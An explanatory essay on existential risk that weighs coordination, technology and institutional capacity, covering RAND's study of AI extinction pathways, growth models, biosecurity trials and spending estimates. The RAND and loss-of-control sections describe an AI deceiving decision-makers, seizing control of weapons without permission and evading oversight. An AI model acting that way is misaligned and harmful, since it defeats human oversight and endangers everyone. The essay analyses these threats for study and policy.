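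A disease would have to kill almost everyone to end humanity. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 survivors. To leave fewer than 4,000 out of eight billion, it would have to kill more than 99.99995%. Even 800,000 survivors would be in trouble if they were spread evenly, because a town of 10,000 would have only one. But a disease would probably not spread evenly, and Vermeer expects some communities to isolate themselves as soon as they understand what is happening.

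Most familiar dangers are unlikely to cause human extinction. One team of climate modellers estimates that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mainly through famine, while another expects much less soot and a milder result. Even under the first estimate, billions would survive. A natural pandemic would have to infect nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it infected, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for this to happen. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both think climate change has a very low chance of causing extinction directly. Others reply that researchers have hardly studied the worst climate scenarios. In one model, very high carbon dioxide levels break up a layer of cloud and add 8°C of warming, though the modellers stress how uncertain this is.

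Engineered organisms are harder to dismiss. In 2024 leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic cells whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They thought such bacteria would probably resist predators and escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Living in a remote place would protect people less from bacteria that could spread through the environment and also infect crops.

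Disasters might also combine. A world recovering from nuclear war, for example, might not be able to divert an asteroid. ÓhÉigeartaigh still thinks extinction is "a very high bar" for several of these threats together. He considers extinction from natural causes extremely unlikely and the chance of extinction from human causes much more uncertain. He suggests that the greatest direct danger may come from technologies nobody has developed yet.

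### RAND's search for an exception

In RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". They asked whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

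RAND researchers considered three ways an AI might start a nuclear war: a government could give it a role in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control without permission. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, they would be too few to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

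The team could not rule out pathogens. A combination of them could probably kill nearly everyone, but the AI would then have to find and kill the surviving isolated communities. It would need robots or human helpers to do this, and the power stations and data centres it ran on would probably fail as their staff died. Combining pathogens with nuclear weapons would be easier, since a less lethal pathogen might be enough if the weapons destroyed the remaining population centres.

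Changing the climate was the most serious threat. Ordinary warming would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, could make the planet uninhabitable. The report called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". However, it was unclear what an AI would add, since people could make the gases without one.

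In all these scenarios, an AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive humans, and a way to keep running without people. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI missing any of the four would fail, but that someone might plausibly build one with all four, perhaps by accident.

The results support the optimists less than the hypothesis would have. The team dismissed nuclear weapons as an extinction threat, could not determine whether pathogens were one, and found that the gases could kill everyone. Protection against the gases also depends partly on international monitoring, which anyone making them would have to evade. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the gases, better pandemic surveillance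 and research on AI safety. The safety research would also reduce smaller, more certain harms, so it need not compete with more urgent problems for money as much as Pinker's argument suggests.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that a highly capable AI would not be limited to the three methods that human researchers thought of. A commenter answered that critics should name a fourth, and that RAND had chosen a narrow question on purpose. The three methods do not cover every possibility, but the possibility of an unknown method does not establish how likely it is.

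### Protection without a plan

Much of what keeps people safe requires no global agreement. Pinker cites predictions that the world would run out of resources. When the easily extracted supply of a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so buyers use less of it or switch to something cheaper, and mining companies open deposits that were too expensive before. Fears of endless population growth faded in a similar way, because people who escape poverty and illiteracy choose to have fewer children. Markets can coordinate people, but these cases require hardly any coordination, since each person gains by adapting regardless of what others do.

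Self-interest can also restrain the powerful. The RAND paper *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* concludes that leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, and that nuclear deterrence discourages aggression. Its argument also relies on institutions and crisis-management mechanisms, some of which states had to build together.

Liability works inside a country by making whoever causes harm pay for it. In a made-up example, a $20 million precaution would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident by one in a thousand. That would prevent $100 million of expected harm, so the precaution is worth buying. But a company with assets of $1 billion cannot pay more than that in damages, so the precaution saves it only $1 million in expected liability, and the company will not buy it. A law that required full insurance could fix this for some accidents, but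 not for extinction, which would leave no court and nobody to compensate.

Good precautions can spread without a treaty, since one laboratory can copy another's safety rules and a government can copy a neighbour's response to an epidemic. This takes time and usually requires a failure somewhere to learn from.

These mechanisms work best when a danger grows slowly, the people causing it suffer much of the harm, and people can correct their mistakes. Resource shortages mostly fit that description. Climate change fits only partly, because nobody has to pay for emitting greenhouse gases unless a government sets a price. An engineered pathogen may spread faster than anyone can adapt, and the prospect of paying damages would not deter someone who wants to kill everybody. Communities that close their borders might save the species, but they would do little for the billions of people outside.

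### Surviving without recovering

Existential risk includes more than extinction, and an AI would need to kill far fewer people to take power than to kill everyone. In its reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory compares this with the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and led the country to surrender. The figure understates what conquest took, because a German army had already invaded. But the Dutch regained their country because outside powers defeated Germany, and humanity would have no outside help if it lost control of the whole world. The Observatory adds that an AI in permanent control could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

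Not every loss of control would be existential. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. People might contain such an incident within days. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not make humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

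Humanity's main protection against extinction is that many people live in many places, but this is little help against a worldwide tyranny or an AI that already holds power. It gives some protection against permanent collapse, since more groups of survivors would have a chance to rebuild. But the most accessible ores and fuels would already be gone, and survivors might lack the machines to reach the rest, although the ruins would hold plenty of scrap metal. A people can also survive and still lose control of its future. Researchers estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Descendants of the survivors are alive today, but colonisers took most of the land and the power to govern it.

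The optimists have a strong case that natural events, nuclear war or ordinary warming won't cause human extinction, and a weaker one for engineered organisms, potent greenhouse gases or advanced AI. Their case against the other existential outcomes depends mainly on recovery, about which there is little evidence. Suppose a global catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening this century. If it happens, it has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 20% chance of leaving survivors who never recover or never regain control. The existential risk is then 2.1%, of which extinction makes up only 0.1 percentage points, so ruling out extinction would remove less than a twentieth of the total. If the 20% were 0.5% instead, extinction would make up two thirds of the risk.

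## The case that technical progress decides

Many of the successes on Pinker's list came from inventions, and survival may depend more on inventions than on agreements. If one country's work can protect everyone, the others don't have to agree to anything. If the safe way to do something is also the cheapest, people will adopt it for their own benefit. If nobody knows a safe way, an agreement to wait achieves nothing unless somebody uses the time to find one.

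A cheap, safe method can change the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma. When its rival held back, a state got 5 points for racing and only 4 for holding back. Suppose engineers invent a safe substitute for the dangerous technology, worth 2 points to any state that holds back from the original. A state that holds back now gets 6 points if its rival also holds back and 2 if its rival races. Racing still gets it 5 and 1, so both states hold back, without inspectors or trust. Any substitute worth more than 1 point would work as well as the fine did, and a single laboratory can invent it.

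Agreement can give researchers more time, but how much that helps depends on how fast they learn. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled an AI developer that must keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling and finish within 30 months, a year longer than it would take at full speed. Without protection, its final system would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months of the developer's entire computing power, the research takes about 17 months and might fit within the deadline. If the research is half as productive, it takes 34 months, and the developer cannot meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline.

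Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan's figures come from the judgements of a forecasting group. In his scenario, going ahead at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Doing the safety research first cuts this to 8%, even at the lowest research productivity at which he shows that the plan meets both limits. This reduction depends on both the research and the delay.

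### Asteroids and vaccines

On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately flew its DART spacecraft, which weighed a little over half a tonne, into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 32 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. The mission cost roughly $325 million, nearly all of it paid by the United States, and no other government had to give anything up.

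Deflection works only if astronomers see the asteroid early. If the drift simply adds up, a push that changes the asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second moves it about 3,200 km in ten years, or half the Earth's radius, but only about 320 km in one year. Astronomers have found more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, but fewer than half of those above 140 metres, which could devastate a region.

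Asteroid deflection is the clearest case of technology making agreement unnecessary, but humanity has survived for so long that natural dangers, including asteroids, probably add little to the risk this century. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that deflection could also be dangerous, because anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it.

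Covid-19 is a harder test. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months later. The previous record was about four years, for the mumps vaccine. Decades of earlier research made this speed possible, and some governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether they would work.

Knowing how to make a Covid-19 vaccine was a single-best-effort good, but people also needed doses. By the end of 2021, roughly three quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Rich countries had reserved most of the early supply, and India restricted exports for much of 2021 while it fought its own epidemic. COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, had aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of that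 year but reached its first billion only in January 2022. Some poor countries also lacked the capacity to use the doses that arrived, because they did not have enough staff or cold storage.

Eleven months could also be too long. An infection that kept doubling every week would reach eight billion people in 33 weeks. Real epidemics slow well before that, but until a vaccine arrives, people depend on isolation, masks and other measures they have to carry out together.

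### Would faster growth make humanity safer?

DART and the vaccines were responses to particular dangers. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argued that technological progress as a whole may reduce existential risk, even if many new technologies are dangerous. The current version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

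Their argument starts with the hazard rate, the chance per year of an existential catastrophe. At a constant 0.1%, humanity has only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years, and catastrophe is almost certain eventually. Long-term survival therefore requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough. If the hazard rate depends on the level of technology, stopping at a dangerous level means living with that danger permanently, while faster progress shortens the time spent at each level.

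In the 2024 version, the hazard rate δ is

δ = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β.

Here *A* is the level of technology, which is also the most society could consume if it gave up nothing for safety. Society consumes a share *x* of this and gives up the rest for safety, including the income lost when a government bans a risky product. The constant *k* sets the scale, α measures how much technology adds to the hazard, and β measures how much the sacrifice reduces it. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling *A* doubles the hazard and halving *x* cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and put the whole gain into safety would therefore halve the hazard while consuming as much as before.

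A richer society is more willing to do this because extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty. The parameter γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption declines. At γ = 1.5, a central estimate in economics, doubling consumption cuts the value of one more dollar by nearly two thirds. Greater wealth also makes the future that the dollar could protect more valuable. A poor society therefore adopts risky technologies as they come, and the hazard rises until people are rich enough to pay for safety. Then it starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), models in which wealth leads people to put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with the data.

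Their simulation begins in 1949 and assumes that technology grows by 2% a year and that the annual hazard is about 0.1% today. The hazard rises until about 2050 and then declines, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving. If technology suddenly leapt ahead by ten years, humanity would skip a decade in which the hazard would have climbed from 0.10% to 0.12%. This would remove about 1.1 percentage points of accumulated risk and raise the chance of survival from 65% to about 65.7%.

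Almost none of that gain comes this century. With the same numbers, the risk from 2024 to 2100 is about 10%. If technology had stopped for good in 2024, the risk would have been about 7%, because the hazard would never have climbed to its peak. The ten-year leap also makes little difference before 2100, because it replaces the skipped decade with a later one that is about as dangerous. In the model, stagnation is fatal only because the 0.1% annual risk never ends, so anyone mainly concerned with reaching 2100 has little reason to speed up technical progress.

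### Where the result fails

If β is no greater than α, safety spending can never keep up with technology unless consumption falls to nothing. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain eventually even under the best policy, because people's desire for more consumption never weakens enough. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is time, which is too slow. Technology must also grow fast enough. With the simulation's parameters, if technology grew as a power of time rather than exponentially, it would have to grow faster than *t*^5.

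The result can also change if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them, as in Bostrom's urn. Suppose progress becomes twice as fast, so humanity spends half as long at each stage. If the yearly hazard also doubles, the total risk stays the same. If it quadruples, because simultaneous experiments make each other more dangerous, the total risk doubles. If it rises by only half, the total risk falls by a quarter. If all the danger comes from developing new technologies, the safest course is to stop developing them altogether.

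The current version, as quoted in 2PM's *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026), a business blog post, still allows for this. It adds that the safest growth rate remains positive "as long as there is any state risk at all", meaning danger from technology that already exists. 2PM concluded that caution should steer progress rather than slow it. That goes further than the model, because a positive growth rate may still be slower than today's.

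The model's most important assumption for the coordination view is that a single planner sets *x* for all of humanity. Because it assumes that humanity is already coordinated, the model cannot show that progress matters more than coordination. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of a 2019 draft, objected that states may spend on dangerous technology for fear of conquest, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly notes that the drift towards safety could fail for lack of coordination. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result, and they cite an argument by Shulman and Thornley that policy on existential risk is already far from optimal.

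### Speeding up the defences

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also showed what can happen when dangerous technology speeds up and protection does not. In their example, the hazard is *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of dangerous technology and the divisor represents safety tools that improve independently of *A*. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the accumulated risk is 2 and the chance of survival is e^−2, or about 14%. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the accumulated risk grows without limit and the chance of survival is zero.

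Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up the development of protective technology instead. In *d/acc* (2025) he restated a programme he had proposed about a year earlier, called "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It favours technology that helps defenders more than attackers. Vaccines and sensors that detect new viruses in sewage are plausible examples. The idea is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, but Bostrom's general remedy also required strong policing and global governance. Buterin emphasises decentralisation, so he prefers protections that do not concentrate power in that way.

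Private investors can begin this work without a treaty. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for companies building defensive technology after his first essay.

Better defences may still lose if attackers improve just as fast. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks in which both sides invest more. In these simple models, the extra investment favours attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high. For example, a small army leaves gaps along a border that an invader can use, while a large enough army can cover the whole border.

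Suppose, as a simplified example, that a software program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance *p* of finding any one of them, independently. The attackers get in if they find at least one flaw that the defenders missed, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^10.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attackers get in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
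| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

At first, more searching mostly gives attackers flaws that nobody has fixed, but eventually defenders find almost every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in the published abstract of *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that such effects may help explain how AI affects security where it scales up existing capabilities.

The example assumes a fixed number of flaws and defenders who repair each one as soon as they find it. If new software keeps adding flaws, the defenders may never reach the bottom row. Even if they do, they must first pass through the middle of the table, and an attack that ends civilisation needs to succeed only once. Repairs are also much slower in biology, where one laboratory can find a weakness but protecting people from it may take billions of doses.

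### How biotechnology widens access to harm

Progress in biology also gives more people the means to do harm. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in 2026 that recipes for biological agents are widely available and that some of the equipment costs a few hundred dollars. Suppose one person in a million would use a doomsday pathogen, and that people able to make one are as likely to use it as anyone else. The chance that at least one of them would use it is about 1% if 10,000 people can make it and 63% if a million can.

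AI might make that group much larger. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has a 322-question test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, according to Hindustan Times. Novices helped by language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61%. AI can also help design viruses. Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* reports that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute made and tested 285 AI-designed genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 worked. Those viruses cannot infect people, and viruses of this kind may help treat bacterial infections.

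Answering questions is different from doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, working alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

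Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was not a significant difference. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of people with them succeeded, compared with 55% of people without them, but this difference was just short of significant (*P* = 0.059). In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that people with the models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

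With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also provided a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into virologists, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help.

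Results on computer tasks were different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, gave novices models from the same period and up to 13 hours per task. The models helped substantially, and the novices beat experts on several tests. But the models often did better alone, which suggests that the novices did not know how to use them well or when to trust them.

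In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalyzed the conversations from Hong's trial. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and that 2026 models did better. If bad advice held the novices back, newer models may remove that obstacle. But the reanalysis assessed the quality of the advice, so only another trial could show whether novices with better advice would finish the work.

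A shortage of hands-on skill may protect people less than many hoped. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argued that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to keep human cells alive.

### Does putting defence first require coordination?

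Building a defence does not in itself require coordination. The United States could safely test asteroid deflection alone, and a country can fund vaccine research whatever its rivals do. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to develop medicines and prevent misuse, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The companies had to agree to contribute, but neither had to give up a technology that its competitors would then develop.

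Whether building the defence first requires coordination can depend on how much money speeds up the research. Suppose a vaccine against a whole family of viruses would take ten years, and several groups will be able to make a dangerous member of that family in eight. If more money cuts the vaccine's development to six years, one rich country can solve the problem. If no amount of money can bring it below nine, everyone able to make the virus must hold back for at least a year. Each may be tempted to go ahead, and they all face the unilateralist's curse.

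Some defences also work only if nearly everyone adopts them. RAND recommends several layers of protection against biological misuse of AI, including checks on the materials an attacker would need. A supplier that checks its customers protects nobody if a competitor abroad will sell to anyone, which makes this defence a weakest-link good.

Technology can therefore replace agreement when the defence arrives in time and one party can provide it to everyone. Otherwise, putting defence first requires coordination. Buterin's proposals for AI allow for both cases. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that he proposed legal liability for those who build, deploy or use AI, as well as a global "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware, which would require worldwide cooperation.

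## The case that the capacity of institutions decides

A vaccine or a virus sensor protects people only if somebody pays for it and uses it. Some protections would be worth their full cost to the government or company that bought them, whatever its rivals did, yet nobody buys them. People who stress institutional capacity think much of the danger persists for this reason. A treaty would not help a government that cannot act in its own interest, because the same government would have to negotiate and carry it out.

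### What safety is worth to one country

Economists estimate the value of safety from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $13 million to prevent an average of one death. That sum is called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated for prices and incomes, gives $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025. American agencies use such figures to decide whether safer roads or cleaner air are worth the cost.

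Suppose a programme cut every American's risk of dying in a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Among 340 million people, that would prevent 340,000 deaths on average. If preventing each death is worth $13 million, the benefit is about $4.4 trillion, or $4.8 trillion at the 2025 value. This excludes any benefit to people abroad or not yet born. If the programme cost less than the benefit to Americans, the United States would gain by paying for all of it, even if other countries contributed nothing. Free riding between countries therefore cannot be the whole reason the United States spends so little on preventing such catastrophes.

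Shulman and Thornley work through a more cautious version in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, and use Ord's estimates to put the chance of one from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI at about 1.85% over the next decade. Their package includes protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear risk, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

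That reduction is worth much less in their calculation than in the simple one. A catastrophe that killed five of nine billion people would spare some Americans, so each American's risk of death falls by only about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range when they wrote, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, discounted by 7% a year. That leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. With assumptions they find more reasonable (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

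The weak point is the estimate that the package would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They don't derive the figure from the measures themselves. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it lowers the chance by 0.062 percentage points. If the chance of catastrophe this decade is 1.85%, that means removing only about a thirtieth of the risk. If the true chance is ten times smaller, it means removing a third, which is a lot to expect from a package of sensors and research grants.

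The argument also works better for some countries than for others. On the cautious assumptions, a country as rich per person as the United States would need just over 200 million people to gain by paying $400 billion alone, and no other country that rich is that large. On the more generous assumptions, 16 million people would be enough. So free riding may still explain why small or poor countries do little, and the neglect that needs another explanation is mainly American. Cooperation also makes larger programmes worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 points. On the cautious assumptions, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worth the cost to a coalition.

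Their argument about pandemics requires less guesswork, because the world has had one. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so that would remove a fifth of the risk, and they think their pandemic measures would do it for less than $32 billion. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and they found that funding to prevent pandemics had not grown much since.

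### How much to spend on AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, approached the question from the other end. Instead of pricing a list of measures, he asked what share of their income selfish people would want to spend on safety. In his model, AI poses a single risk of extinction, which strikes or passes after about ten years. People can consume their income or use some of it to reduce the risk. The best share to spend, *s*, satisfies

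*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*.

Here δ is the risk, η is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and the average American consumes $56,000 a year, *V* is about 180. If the risk is 1% and η is only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 1.8% of their income.

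That is a rough lower figure. In the full model, Jones assumes that unlimited spending could remove half of the 1% risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that amount. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Nobody knows the true values, so he ran ten million simulations with different ones. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

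The recommended spending is zero when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1% and nothing else changes, people should spend nothing. So a government that spends nothing may be rational if it has good reason to think the risk is small or the research wouldn't help. It seems less likely that governments have studied the question and reached that conclusion. One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion, and Shulman and Thornley put the whole world's spending on preventing an AI catastrophe at under $100 million a year when they wrote.

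The model is less informative about one country acting alone, because it assumes that everyone shares one risk and decides together how much to spend on reducing it. If American research made American systems safer but left Chinese ones as dangerous as before, American spending would remove less of the risk, and the best amount to spend might be much lower. Safety methods that developers everywhere wanted to copy would avoid this problem. Jones also takes the development of AI as given, so his figures cover spending to make AI safer but not the option of slowing its development.

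### Why governments might neglect their own interest

Some free riding happens inside countries. In the simple calculation, the programme is worth $13,000 to each American. If a citizen spends a year campaigning for it and raises the chance that Congress adopts it by one in a million, her work is worth, on average, $4.4 million to the country and 1.3 cents to her. Shulman and Thornley observe that politicians and regulators also lack incentives to act, since few voters know about the risks.

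By the wide definition, this is another coordination problem, but it is the kind that governments exist largely to solve among their own citizens, through taxes and laws. When a government fails to do so, its citizens need a better government more than they need a treaty with a rival.

Disbelief is a simpler explanation, since people find it hard to picture a disaster that has never happened. An official who asks for billions to prevent one has no past cases to show the finance ministry. There may also be no institution responsible for preventing such disasters. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* notes that global catastrophic risks remain largely outside mainstream public health work, although they threaten more lives than most of the problems health agencies work on.

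A stranger explanation is that fear of extinction makes people care less about preventing it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, start from the fact that people who may die soon have less reason to save. Parents who care about their children still have some reason, because the children will enjoy what they leave behind, but extinction would leave no heirs. In a model with a stable population of such families, the yearly risk of extinction is the only reason to discount the future. A benefit 50 years away keeps 95% of its value if that risk is 0.1%, but only 61% if it is 1%. A higher risk therefore makes long-term investments look worse, including those that would make extinction less likely.

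Jones's model gives the opposite result. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises the best level of spending from 15.8% of GDP to 23.2%. The results differ because people in Jones's model face the danger only once, and those who survive can expect long lives. In Growiec and Prettner's model the danger returns every year, so humanity can expect about 100 more years at a yearly risk of 1%, but only 50 at 2%. Permanently cutting the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points adds 11 years at 1% but fewer than three at 2%. The paradox is therefore most worrying if people come to believe that the danger will never end.

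The paradox doesn't explain the present neglect very well. Growiec and Prettner write that politicians act as if the risk were about zero, and people can't become impatient because of a risk they don't acknowledge. Economists' models already discount the future by about 5% a year for other reasons, and an extra 0.1% for extinction risk would hardly change that. The paper contains no evidence on how real people respond to news about extinction. It does identify an exception to the paradox. People who are convinced that a measure will work can expect a longer future, so they have more reason to pay for it. Campaigners might conclude that they should talk about remedies at least as much as about the danger.

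### Covid-19 as a test of capacity

All governments faced the same virus, but some countries had much higher death rates than others. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, report more than four deaths per 1,000 people in Bulgaria and no more than two in neighbouring Turkey. Bolivia and Colombia differed in the same way. These countries belonged to the same international system, so differences in global agreements could not explain the gaps.

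Expert measures of preparedness didn't account for it either. Bollyky and colleagues studied 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted infection rates for factors such as altitude, season and income, and adjusted death rates among the infected for age and health. They compared the results with scores for pandemic preparedness and health care, including the Global Health Security Index, which rates each country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Countries with higher scores did not have meaningfully lower infection rates or death rates among the infected. Burundi and the Philippines ranked low but did well on both.

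Trust was a better predictor. Infections were lower where people trusted their government, and lower still where they trusted each other. If these links were causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country might have prevented 13% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in other people might have prevented 40%. That is a big assumption, because countries where people trust each other also tend to have less corruption and less inequality, and the team tested each factor separately. Trust had no link with the death rate among the infected, and the background factors the team adjusted for left about 60% of the variation in infections unexplained.

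Other researchers blame poor data for the finding that preparedness helped little. A country with few tests and weak records misses many of its deaths and so looks safer than it is. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* links better preparation to fuller records. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute much of rich countries' apparent disadvantage to misclassified deaths and to those countries' older populations and earlier outbreaks. The pattern also changed over time. Among large EU countries and Britain, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that better-prepared countries tended to have higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52) and lower ones by July 2021 (−0.55).

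Counting excess deaths avoids some of these problems, because it includes every death above the number expected without a pandemic. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, adjusted excess deaths for under-reporting and age. According to NTI's *New study shows robust pandemic preparedness strongly linked to lower COVID-19 mortality*, they found that better-prepared countries had significantly fewer of these deaths. NTI helped create the index, so it had an interest in the result, but the method is reasonable. However, the Lancet team had also corrected for missing deaths, so bad records alone can't explain why the two studies disagree.

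A newer analysis suggests that wealth explains part of the link. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 59 countries, mostly richer ones with complete monthly records. Countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and was no longer significant in most years. Smaller groups make any real effect harder to detect, so this doesn't show that preparation is useless. Of the index's six parts, only early detection and the "risk environment", which covers social and political conditions, were significantly linked to excess deaths in 2021.

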